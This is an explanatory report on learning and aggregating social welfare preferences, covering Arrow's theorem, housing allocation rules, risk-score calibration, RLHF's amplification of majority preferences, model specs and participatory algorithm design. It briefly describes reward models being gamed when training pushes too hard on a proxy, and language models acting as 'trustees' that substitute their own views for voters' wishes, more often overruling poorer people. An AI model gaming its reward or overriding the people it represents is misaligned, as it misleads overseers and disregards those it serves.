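*Learning Social Welfare Functions* presents a method for estimating a policymaker's welfare function from past decisions instead of asking new questions. The method suits an official with a long record, though it will repeat the official's oversights.

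### When rankings are all there is

A power mean needs numbers for how much each person benefits. Often a city has only rankings, for example from a survey that asks residents to put three plans in order. Arrow's theorem applies here. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, when there are more than two options, no method of turning people's rankings into one social ranking can meet five conditions at once. The method must:

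- handle any rankings that people might have;
- always produce a ranking, never a cycle;
- put A above B whenever everyone does;
- have no dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail;
- compare A with B using only people's preferences between those two.

The theorem therefore rules out an all-purpose formula that turns rankings into what the city wants. A city can still get around this by dropping a condition or collecting more information.

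Sometimes people's opinions have enough structure to make cycles impossible. Suppose the options are to spend $2 million, $5 million or $8 million on shelters, and each resident has a favourite amount and likes the others less the further they are from it. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then always produces a ranking with the median voter's favourite first. Some political scientists think that discussion before a vote can give opinions this kind of structure. Discussion is unlikely to help when three groups are dividing a fixed budget and each wants more for itself, because any split can lose to another that takes from one group and gives to the other two.

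The city could also drop the last condition and use the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every rival that a person ranks below it. Developers of language models already do something similar. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under idealised conditions, standard preference learning ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count. The Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable over options that divide them, so a proposal for a new shelter with passionate supporters and opponents would tend to do badly.

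Borda counts are also sensitive to near-copies of an option. Suppose three residents prefer rent help to supported flats and two prefer the flats. Rent help wins 3 points to 2. If someone adds a slightly worse version of the flats, which everyone ranks just below the original, rent help gets 6 points and the original flats get 7, so the flats win although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues report that standard preference learning has the same weakness, which matters because language models produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble others.

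If majority preferences form a cycle, the city could draw lots. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which set the odds so that no other option or mixture of options would beat the draw on average. If three plans form a perfectly even cycle, each gets a one-third chance. That may be acceptable for choosing between similar projects, but few councils would want to justify a lottery to people who lost their housing because of it.

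The most useful escape for welfare policy is to compare how well off people are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives an example in which Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and the government considers moving some money from Peter to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against, but their preferences would be the same if Paul were the rich one. A method that uses only preferences therefore has to treat taking from the poor like taking from the rich. According to the same entry, Sen's answer was to add comparable measures of welfare or information about capabilities.

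The welfare functions the city can use depend on what it can compare. Berdoz and Wattenhofer set this out for methods that meet Arrow's other conditions and treat everyone equally. If officials can compare gains between people but not how well off they are, they can use the sum. If they can tell who is worse off but not by how much, they can use the minimum or the maximum. If they can make both comparisons, they can choose among all three. The other functions in the family, including the product, require statements such as "Bob is twice as well off as Alice". Officials can often tell that a person sleeping outdoors is worse off than a tenant with rent arrears, but would struggle to say how many times worse off. This is a practical argument for paying attention to the worst off, independent of the moral arguments.

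The way developers collect preferences also limits what they can maximise. If half the people in a survey choose plan A and half choose plan B, they may all be nearly indifferent, or they may be two camps with strong and opposite views. One comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model of voters, one comparison each is enough to find an option with close to the highest total welfare, but not to learn how unevenly an option spreads its benefits. Two comparisons each are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. Without the second comparison, which takes little effort to add, a developer who wanted to give weight to inequality would lack the information to do so.

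### How institutions already ration

Hospitals, housing offices and charities that distribute food had to decide who comes first long before they had algorithms. The political theorist Jon Elster studied their methods, which include lotteries, queues, quotas and principles based on how well off people are, and called the subject local justice. Das argues that designers of AI systems should learn from these institutions because their principles often do not match any standard welfare function.

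Three of the principles can each select a different person. Suppose a programme has one place, and each applicant is scored on how well off they are. The place would raise Ana from 1 to 3, Ben from 4 to 8, and Carla from 8 to 9. Ana comes first by greatest need, Ben by greatest gain, and Carla by best final outcome. Das gives a real example of each. Homelessness services in most of the United States put the most vulnerable first, military doctors treat those whom treatment will help most, and some selective state schools admit pupils who are already exceptional, even if the school adds little.

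Elster called this justice local because a principle that suits one setting may not suit another. Transplant services commonly put the sickest patients first, although operating earlier on healthier patients might produce better results overall. Das explains that people would otherwise feel that society could abandon them, a harm that a total of life years leaves out. In a short emergency, people seem more willing to accept giving priority to the patients who would gain most. Part of the reason may be that this principle often sacrifices less total welfare than putting the most vulnerable first, as Das and two colleagues found.

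Existing practice can be a bad guide. In the 1960s, a Seattle committee chose which patients would get kidney dialysis, relying heavily on its members' ideas of social worth, especially economic status. A system that learned from those decisions would have learned the same prejudice. Das also warns that a series of decisions can each be fair locally and still add up to serious disadvantage for one group. A single man might come last for housing, shelter and cash help, each time for a defensible reason, and end up with nothing. An adviser that works for only one department would never detect the combined effect.

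### Who waits when money runs short

Institutions usually put such principles into practice by sorting people into categories. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. Under hierarchical priority, the first category gets everything it needs before the second gets anything, and so on down the list. If the money runs out partway through a category, everyone in that category has an equal chance of receiving what is left. Under weighted priority, each category gets a fixed share of the budget.

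A hypothetical city has 100 housing places to allocate among 60 families and 200 single adults. Under a hierarchy that puts families first, all 60 families get a place and the remaining 40 places give each single adult a 20% chance. Under weights that give families 70% of the places and single adults 30%, all the families get a place, each single adult has a 15% chance, and 10 places stand empty unless the city gives them to single adults. If the city has only 50 places, the hierarchy gives each family an 83% chance and single adults none. The weights give each family a 58% chance and each single adult a 7.5% chance.

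The two rules also respond differently when more people need help. If 30 more families arrive while there are still 100 places, then under the hierarchy all 90 families get a place, and the chance for single adults falls from 20% to 5%. With weights, single adults keep their 15% chance and the families' chance falls to 78%, because a fixed share protects single adults' places even when more families need them.

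Moon and Guha are mainly interested in groups that cut across the categories. Using October 2024 figures for the shelter population of a large North American city, they compared refugee claimants with everyone else under two rules that favour families. Neither rule mentions refugees, and both treat everyone within a category alike. With enough housing for 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of non-refugees would get a place under the hierarchy. An official might think this gap of about one percentage point trivial, but a non-refugee in the shelter might notice that refugees had a 26% better chance. With weights of 70% and 30%, that relative advantage fell to 13%.

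Moon and Guha describe the disparities under a hierarchy as potentially "explosive" when resources are scarce. The ratio can become very large if one group has hardly any members in the top category. In their shelter example, however, it levels off once only families are getting places, because it then depends on what share of each group lives in families. Their model covers only a single round of allocation, but a city should still calculate both the gap and the ratio for the budget it actually has. A rule that looked harmless when there was housing for half the people in shelters may shut out a whole category when there is housing for one in twenty.

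### Equal scores and unequal errors

Many priority systems rank people by a predicted risk, such as the chance of losing their home within a year. Officials reasonably want the score to be calibrated, which means that it corresponds to the same actual risk in every group. If 100 people in any group have a score of 0.6, about 60 of them should go on to lose their homes. Officials also want the score to be as accurate in one group as in another, both for people who are at risk and for people who are not.

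Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can have all of these properties only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same overall rate of the outcome. A score can come close to having them all only if the situation is close to one of those two cases. The result applies to human judgement as well as to algorithms.

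An example shows where the conflict comes from. Groups A and B have 100 households each. In group A, 50 households will lose their homes, and in group B, 20 will. Each household's score is either 0.6 or 0.1.

| | Households scoring 0.6 | Of these, will lose home | Households scoring 0.1 | Of these, will lose home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 48 | 20 | 2 |
| Group B | 20 | 12 | 80 | 8 |

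The score is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of high scorers and 10% of low scorers lose their homes in both groups. But if the city helps everyone who scores 0.6, it misses 2 of the 50 households in group A that would lose their homes (a 4% exclusion error rate) and 8 of the 20 in group B (40%). Inclusion errors are more common in group A, where the city helps 64% of the households that would have kept their homes anyway, compared with 10% in group B.

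Critics of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Defenders replied that its scores were calibrated. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that both claims were true. A high score hurts a defendant but helps someone in a housing queue, so a housing department should worry most about people at risk who get low scores.

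Calibration alone offers little protection. The city could give everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.2. Both scores would be calibrated, and nobody in group B would reach the front of the queue. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) describes how someone can make a score appear calibrated by ignoring information, and compares this to redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

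The theorem leaves the city free to decide which errors matter most. It could reserve some places for low scorers in group B, but each place it moves will prevent fewer evictions on average, because only 10% of those households will lose their homes, compared with 60% of high scorers. The city could also try to find out more about those 80 households. If caseworkers learned that the 8 at risk had all recently lost a job, the city could add job loss to the score and reach them without taking places from anyone at higher risk.

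## How developers and purchasers set a model's values

A city that ranks housing applicants by formula can add a floor or change the value of p, and the next ranking will reflect the change. A language model has no setting of that kind. Most of its priorities come from training, which the developer designed with thousands of other uses in mind. The city can still give the model instructions, and a purchaser as large as a national government can write conditions into the contract.

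### Learning from pairs of answers

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits preference learning with the success of ChatGPT, although it is now only one stage of a longer process. It starts with a model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person, called a rater, picks the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer A a score r(A). Training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible under this formula:

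P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to choose either. The further one answer's score is above the other's, the closer its chance of being chosen gets to 100%.

The developer then trains the original model to write answers that score highly. The reward is only a proxy for what people want, so a model trained too hard on it can learn to write bad answers with good scores. Developers limit this by subtracting a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training then maximises:

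average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With a large β the model stays close to where it began, and with a small β the reward dominates. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the known solution to this problem to work out how a fully trained model would behave. For two answers, it comes to:

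odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose raters compare two answers to the city's question about its $10 million. Answer A recommends rent help and answer B recommends supported flats, and 60% of raters prefer A. The reward model fits this by scoring A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or ln 1.5. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the odds of A become e^(ln 1.5/0.1), or about 58 to 1. The trained model will recommend rent help about 98% of the time.

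The result depends on β and on the starting model. This table shows how often the trained model gives answer A when 60% of raters prefer it.

| | Starting model gives A 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| β = 0.5 | 20% | 69% | 95% |
| β = 0.1 | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |

Only one of the nine combinations reproduces the raters' split. In the left-hand column, a high β makes the starting model's preference outweigh the majority's, because the penalty keeps the trained model close to what it learned from internet text. Starting odds are rarely even in practice. When Xiao and colleagues generated random pairs of answers with two small models, the starting model usually favoured one answer almost completely, possibly because longer answers are less probable word for word. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the minority's answer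 almost disappears. With no penalty, a majority of 51% would be enough to cause it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the damage falls disproportionately on groups under-represented in the preference data.

This amplification is useful for many questions. If 60% of raters can add up a budget correctly, the model should not get it wrong 40% of the time. The amplification is a problem when people disagree because their values differ. Raters often disagree. Xiao and colleagues cite two studies in which trained raters disagreed with each other or with researchers on 37% and 23% of comparisons.

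If 300 councils put the same housing question to the same model, about five would be told to build flats, the answer that 40% of raters preferred, and the other 295 would have no sign that raters were closely divided. Reproducing the split exactly would be little better, because chance would then decide which 120 councils were told to build flats. A council would learn more from an answer that set out both plans and explained why people disagree about them. Preference learning can produce such answers only if the model writes some during training and the reward model scores them highly.

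### When the majority cares less

Pooling also ignores how much each person cares. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families pay for college. Most users are well off and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Poorer students lose information they may need to attend college at all, in exchange for a slight benefit to the majority.

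Suppose that out of every 100 students, 80 each lose 1 point of benefit by having to read about the grant, and the other 20 each gain 10 points. Mentioning the grant produces a net gain of 120 points, but the response that mentions it loses 80% of the comparisons.

The reward model gets no information about who is rich and who is poor. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this kind of missing information hidden context, and prove that standard preference learning without it amounts to a Borda count. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many there are. Collecting more data of the same kind would therefore not have saved the grant. Raters also have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as voters do in a Borda election.

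Their remedy is to have the reward model give each answer a spread of scores instead of a single one. A wide spread suggests that something missing from the data, such as the rater's income, affects how people judge the answer. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the reward model which goal each rater had. In one version of the method, the text of the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with at least 77% when the raters all had the same goal.

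A developer can then train towards the low end of the spread, so that an answer scores well only if hardly anyone would object to it. On prompts designed to trick a model into helping with harm, the ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The best of the cautious versions did so 13% of the time, but was about two percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness. In policy advice, this approach would work much like maximising the minimum, so it might have kept the Pell Grant in. It could also let the neighbours who most dislike a shelter block it. The experiment separated two sets of instructions to raters, which is easier than separating rich from poor, and no method can detect disagreement from people who were not asked.

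Xiao and colleagues instead replace the penalty for moving away from the starting model with a reward for variety, designed so that a 60/40 split among raters stays 60/40 in the trained model. The method made one small model produce nearly meaningless text when applied to every possible string of words. They then restricted it to answers that were already fairly likely under the starting model, which reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% in one model and 41% in another, both tiny by current standards. The method also treats the reward model's percentages as correct, so it would preserve the preferences of an unrepresentative panel of raters.

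### Training on written principles

Developers also write down the values they want. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, the developer uses a document of principles at two stages of training, as Lambert explains. In the first stage, a model answers a question, criticises its answer against a principle, such as whether the answer encourages violence, and rewrites it. After several rounds, the developer trains the model on the final versions. In the second stage, a language model, instead of a human rater, reads a question, two answers and some of the principles, and chooses the answer that follows those principles better. The developer then trains the model on these choices as it would on human ones.

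This replaces thousands of separate opinions with a text that outsiders can read and criticise. It also changes the kind of error. Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback as the reverse. If a model acts as the judge and always interprets "fair" as "the same amount for everyone", it will choose equal shares in every comparison. The views of the 40% who might have disagreed are then missing from the data before β is applied.

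Developers have since used such documents in more ways. OpenAI has trained reasoning models to refer to its written policies when they work out an answer. Anthropic now trains directly on a longer text that explains the reasons behind its principles. Developers also write rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for judging answers to a particular prompt. A rubric for a budget question could require the answer to name every group that would receive nothing, which is easier to check than a general instruction to be fair. Other projects have asked members of the public to draft the principles, or fine-tuned models on people's judgements of fairness.

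How closely a model follows its document is a separate matter. OpenAI reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that its models followed the document significantly better than its best system of the previous May, but still had plenty of room for improvement. Lambert considers how much effort developers put into this a major unknown. A mediocre document that a company works hard to follow may lead to a better-behaved model than an excellent one it neglects.

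### What the documents ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It ranks rules by authority, and a business that builds a product on the model, or a person using it, can override the lower-ranked ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in an earlier version. Those on politics include assuming an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any part of the spectrum of opinion. Users can override both. Other rules prohibit lying and helping with the targeted manipulation of political views, and require the model to uphold fairness. In the August 2026 version, a model asked about fundamental human rights violations should state clearly that they are wrong.

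Several of OpenAI's rules protect people outside the conversation by covering privacy, hateful content, illegal activity and imminent real-world harm. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* gives two examples from an earlier version of the rulebook. ChatGPT should help a user start a tobacco company without raising ethical questions, but should not help forge a doctor's signature, which is illegal. A housing rule that shuts people out can also be legal, and a model that followed the tobacco example closely would draft one without comment.

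Anthropic's January 2026 constitution relies more on judgement. The company wants its Claude models to be seen as fair by people across the political spectrum, to use neutral terms, and generally not to volunteer opinions on heated political questions. Businesses that use Claude can change some of these defaults. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about the people its actions affect, including those outside the conversation. Claude should weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, and how vulnerable the people involved are. The constitution lists fairness, justice and equality among the values Claude should consider, without ranking them.

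Of the two, Anthropic's approach gives a model more reason to mention the people on the street when a city asks how to spend $10 million. But neither company has told its models how many households at risk of eviction are worth one supported flat, and it would be odd if a private company had settled that for every city in the world. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that publishing such rules is partly about fairness, since people can object to unfair treatment by a model only if they can find out what it is meant to do. This works for someone using ChatGPT, but a person refused a flat on a model's advice may not know that a model was involved.

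### Gaps and contradictions

A document can also give a model conflicting guidance. To look for such conflicts, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They had language models write requests in which an answer could not fully serve both values in a pair. They then gave more than 300,000 of these requests to twelve models from four companies and scored how far each answer favoured each value. The models' answers diverged substantially in over 70,000 cases.

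One user asked about charging different prices in regions with different incomes. One OpenAI model stressed fairness to poorer customers, and another stressed the market. Three other models checked the answers against OpenAI's document, and both answers failed its rule about objectivity. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a truly neutral answer to such a question may not exist. A city faces the same pricing question when it sets bus fares or water charges.

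All five of OpenAI's models broke the company's rules on 9.7% of the requests where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% of those where their answers were similar. The models judging the answers often disagreed too. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48% of the answers and o3 in 36%, mostly because they interpreted the rules differently. Zhang and colleagues also found requests on which very different answers all passed, so two models could presumably recommend opposite budgets and both comply in full. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a review of such tests, points out that raters and training algorithms have a lot of discretion because they have to settle whatever the principles leave open.

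Models may also disagree for reasons unrelated to the document, such as differences in ability. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined the text itself. It divided the Model Spec of August 2026 into 405 rules, each with a condition and a required behaviour, and grouped rules of equal authority on related matters. A language model then searched each group for contradictions. To report one, it had to describe a concrete situation in which both rules applied, no answer could satisfy both, and nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. The model reported 13 contradictions, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them.

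The 405 rules contain only five contradictions, but two of them could easily affect public services. One rule requires a model to obey local law, and another requires it to tell users when it has left something out for legal reasons. These rules conflict if a government bans both the information and any notice that it was left out. The other contradiction arises when software, rather than a person, will read the output. One rule requires the model to carry out the instruction without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. Suppose a housing office uses a model to translate tenants' letters straight into its case system, and one tenant writes that her appeal is due in June when it was due in May. The model can translate the sentence without comment or add a warning, but either choice breaks one of the rules.

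OpenAI responded positively and began discussing the findings internally. When Xie and colleagues gave a model the whole document in one prompt and asked for contradictions, it reported 16, and none of them held up, so this simple approach may not work for cities that want to check their own rules.

### The purchaser's conditions

Purchasers can set conditions on a model's values. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the neutrality condition partly by disclosing, for example, the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives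 before any conversation) or written specification. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the rules, the vendor may have to pay for removing the model.

The White House budget office followed with guidance in December 2025. The office told agencies to obtain basic documents about each model and its acceptable uses, and to give users a way to report answers that break the two principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and were to amend existing contracts where practicable. These rules do not bind a city that buys the same model, although a vendor may well prefer to sell the same version to everyone.

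Neutrality is desirable because federal agencies serve people who voted for either party, and a lean in one widely used model would be repeated across many decisions. There is evidence of such a lean. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* mentions a British study that found a liberal bias in ChatGPT on subjects such as immigration and climate change. OpenAI calls such biases bugs. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that four models from OpenAI and Anthropic leaned liberal when asked for their own views on contested policies.

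The main argument against neutrality as a standard is that someone has to define it. The order calls "diversity, equity and inclusion" an ideology and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among its concepts. Yet it is a fact about a public programme that White clients in Los Angeles tended to get higher scores on the housing questionnaire, and an adviser on housing should mention it. The order also requires truthfulness, which ought to protect that answer, but a vendor that could lose a contract might still decide it is safer to train the model to avoid the subject.

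An AI adviser cannot rank policies neutrally. It can describe rent help and supported flats even-handedly, but ranking one above the other means taking a side on how much need should count. Neutrality is more useful as a standard for how the adviser treats the people who consult it. An agency can test this by requesting the same analysis for a Republican and a Democratic official, or by reversing the wording of a proposal, and checking whether the advice changes when it shouldn't. The elected body spending the money should set the priorities in writing, where voters can see them.

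### Law as training data

Nay and Daily (2022), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Humans through Public Policy*, propose training models on law, where elected bodies have already recorded many of their priorities. They argue that nobody can specify in advance how an AI system should act in every situation, but that a democracy keeps producing rules, standards and precedents that combine citizens' values across a huge range of situations. The US federal government alone produces about a million pages of bills and regulations a year. Unlike a panel of raters, legislators answer to voters, and their decisions are public.

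As a demonstration, Nay and Daily describe a system that read bills in Congress and predicted which companies each would help or hurt. It used the predictions to build one share portfolio that should gain from Republican policies and another that should gain from Democratic ones. In line with the election results, the Republican portfolio did better around the 2016 election and the Democratic one pulled ahead during 2020.

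That is decent evidence that a model can learn what laws do, but not that it will adopt the values behind them. Nay and Daily call the result "comprehension" and reserve "understanding" for a model that can apply what it has learned to quite different tasks. They suggest training a model on the exams and compliance manuals for financial advisers, then testing whether it breaks fewer rules when it manages investments.

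They also acknowledge that public policy leaves out many important values and that democratic policy-making is imperfect. The more serious problem for a policy adviser is that law itself excludes some people. Since 1996, for example, US law has barred many lawful immigrants from several federal benefits for their first five years in the country. An adviser must account for this, or it will recommend help that an agency cannot legally give. But if it has also learned from the statute that recent immigrants matter less, it will leave them out of a city programme that the statute does not cover. Law is therefore better used to limit what an adviser may recommend than to teach it whom to care about. Training on bills is even riskier, because most bills never pass.

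### Delegates and trustees

A developer who knew everyone's preferences would still have to decide whether the model should follow them. Political theorists distinguish between delegates, who vote as their constituents would, and trustees, who use their own judgement about what is good for their constituents. Fulay and colleagues tested language models in each role.

They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote on a series of proposals. As trustees, they estimated how well off the person would be after a "yes" and after a "no", and voted for the higher total. In one version, a model gave each option a score u from 0 to 100 for each of the next six five-year periods, and the researchers added them up:

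U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts, with each period weighted α times as much as the one before. Suppose that over six periods a "yes" scores 40 in the first and 70 in each later one, while a "no" scores 60 throughout. "Yes" has the higher total at α = 1, 390 to 360, but "no" does at α = 0.3, by about 86 to 70.

When models acting as trustees gave full weight to the long term, their votes on contested issues moved towards the answers they gave when they had no voter to represent. GPT-4o's votes matched those answers 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee. For Claude Sonnet, the figure rose from 57% to 72%. On whether the government should provide or pay for housing for homeless people, average agreement across the four models rose from about 66% to 95%.

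The change varied widely between groups. When the models acted as delegates, their votes on behalf of Republicans matched their own views 19% of the time, compared with 62% when they acted as trustees. For Democrats, the figure fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. It rose from 54% to 76% for people earning less than $50,000 but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000, so a trustee would overrule poor people more often than rich ones.

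Fulay and colleagues see a benefit on questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. On these questions, trustees generally voted with the experts more often than delegates did. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for instance, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' own views matched the experts' on every one of these questions, so we cannot tell from this study whether the trustees reasoned well about each voter's future or simply voted for what the models already believed. Since the voters were invented, nobody could ask them whether they felt well served or whether the delegates had predicted their votes correctly.

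The case for a model that acts as a trustee is strongest for people who have come to expect less, such as a man who rates his shelter bunk 6 out of 10. A model acting as a delegate would report that he is fairly content, while a trustee might recognize that he needs a flat. But the trustee might also recommend a flat across the city, away from his only friends. An AI adviser could run both versions and show the council where they differ, and someone should then talk to the people in those cases.

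## Experiments that take values from the people affected

Another way to give a system values is to ask people what it should do and build their answers into it. In five experiments published between 2019 and 2024, researchers did this for systems that matched kidney patients with donors, distributed donated food, divided money in a game, answered questions as a chatbot, and drafted statements about public policy. The language models in these experiments are now obsolete, but a city that consults its residents still has to decide whom to ask, how to combine their answers, and whether anyone can block the result.

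### Judging for other people

Someone who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate but not a medical match. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors, and in several countries algorithms choose the swaps. Sometimes different sets of swaps would help the same number of patients. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used the public's views to choose between such sets.

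They recruited people in 2016 and 2017 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. First, 100 people each listed four facts about a patient that a policy should consider and four that it should not. The most common answers were age, health problems linked to behaviour, and general health, although the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Another 289 people then chose between pairs of imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had no other major illness or had skin cancer in remission. Everyone judged all 28 possible pairs of the eight resulting kinds of patient.

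The researchers used the answers to give each kind of patient a score. When two patients are compared, each one's chance of being chosen is their score divided by the sum of the two scores, which is another form of the formula from preference learning. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank was chosen in 94% of comparisons and scored 1. The 70-year-old heavy drinker with a history of cancer was chosen in 6.4% and scored about 0.003.

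The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It uses the scores only to choose between sets of swaps that reach that number, so it never gives up a transplant to favour a preferred patient. In 20 simulations of five years each, the ordinary and adapted algorithms both matched about 62% of patients. The ordinary one treated all eight kinds of patient alike, while the adapted one matched the most popular kind nearly twice as often as the least popular. The patients who clearly lost out were 70-year-olds with a history of heavy drinking, cancer, or both.

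Almost all of that loss fell on patients who were already hard to match, such as those with blood type O. The size of the gaps between scores hardly mattered. When the researchers kept the order but compressed the scores to between 0.993 and 1, nearly the same patients got kidneys. Even a tiny difference in scores decides a tie, so a mild public preference can reduce a patient's chance of getting a kidney as much as a strong one.

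One reason to ask the public is that, as Freedman and colleagues point out, medical training doesn't obviously help anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children. But they advise against using the weights they derived from respondents' answers in a real kidney exchange. The respondents may not have been typical of the population, and nobody told them the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. The researchers would also want patients, donors and surgeons to take part.

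The respondents also penalized patients more for heavy drinking than for cancer in remission, which may reflect a judgment about blame rather than about who would benefit from a kidney. Most of them thought race should not count, and leaving it out was meant to keep prejudice out of the algorithm. Yet nine people wanted to consider a patient's criminal record and four wanted to exclude it; for contribution to society, the split was seven to three. Neither was used, but only because few people had thought of them. A survey that suggested more attributes could easily have brought back the ideas of social worth that the Seattle dialysis committee relied on in the 1960s. Public opinion is useful evidence, but before anyone votes, an accountable body should decide which facts about a patient to exclude.

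One score for each kind of patient also hides disagreement among respondents. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* addressed this problem in 2020, using survey data from the same group at Duke University.

### Giving a vote to people who do the work

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) consulted people with direct experience of the decision. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to shelters, food pantries and similar organisations. Employees chose the destinations by hand, often based on convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

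Over a year, 23 people drawn from staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations helped to design an algorithm for choosing which organisation receives each donation. Each person answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation, given facts such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the weeks since each organisation's last delivery. The researchers fitted a model to each person's answers. Those who stayed to the end also wrote their own scoring rules, then chose whichever of the two represented them better. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rules.

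The two methods could produce different values from the same person. One manager's written rules favoured poorer areas, but her answers about individual cases gave more weight to short journeys, because the cases reminded her of running the service day to day. She decided that the model based on those answers was more realistic. Asking residents for general principles may therefore produce different values from asking them to judge cases, and a city should probably do both.

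For each donation, every participant's model ranks the available organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. The participants chose unequal voting weights, on average giving 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. With three staff members and eight recipient organisations, each staff member's model had about five times the influence of a recipient's. An employee sees the top twelve suggestions and makes the final choice.

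The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received least would have got about 20% of the donations instead of 5%. More food would have gone to poor areas, and the median journey would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Choosing destinations at random would have spread the food even more evenly, so the more equal spread is weak evidence that participation helped. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, since neither the staff's choices nor random ones produced it. But one manager with a sensible formula might have done as well, which the experiment did not test.

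The people who ate the food had no vote, because the charity did not have their contact details, for privacy reasons, and Lee and colleagues thought recipients knew too little about deliveries to weigh the effects on everyone else. Staff at the shelters and pantries represented them instead. These staff probably know a good deal about what their clients need, but they also have their own work to protect. A client without a kitchen might care most about whether the food needs cooking, which was not among the eight facts in the model. All but one of the participants were white, which the researchers attribute to relying on volunteers.

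### What a majority will vote for

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used votes as the objective. Groups of four people played a game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of up to 10 coins each. Players could keep their coins or put some into a shared fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

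The researchers compared three standard rules. Suppose one player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while three others have 2 coins each and contribute both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| How the rule divides the fund | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| By coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| By the share of their own coins that each contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

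The third rule rewards poorer players for giving everything they had. It also gives the rich player a reason to stop contributing, since contributing 5 coins returns only 2.5.

To look for a more popular rule, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate earlier players. They then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to find a rule that would win as many of the imitation players' votes as possible. New human players tried this rule and one of the standard ones for ten rounds each, then voted on which to use for a final game. Among 2,508 people, the trained rule won 66% of votes against equal shares, 61% against the second rule and 54.5% against the third. When the poorer players had only 2 or 4 coins, there was no reliable difference between it and the third rule.

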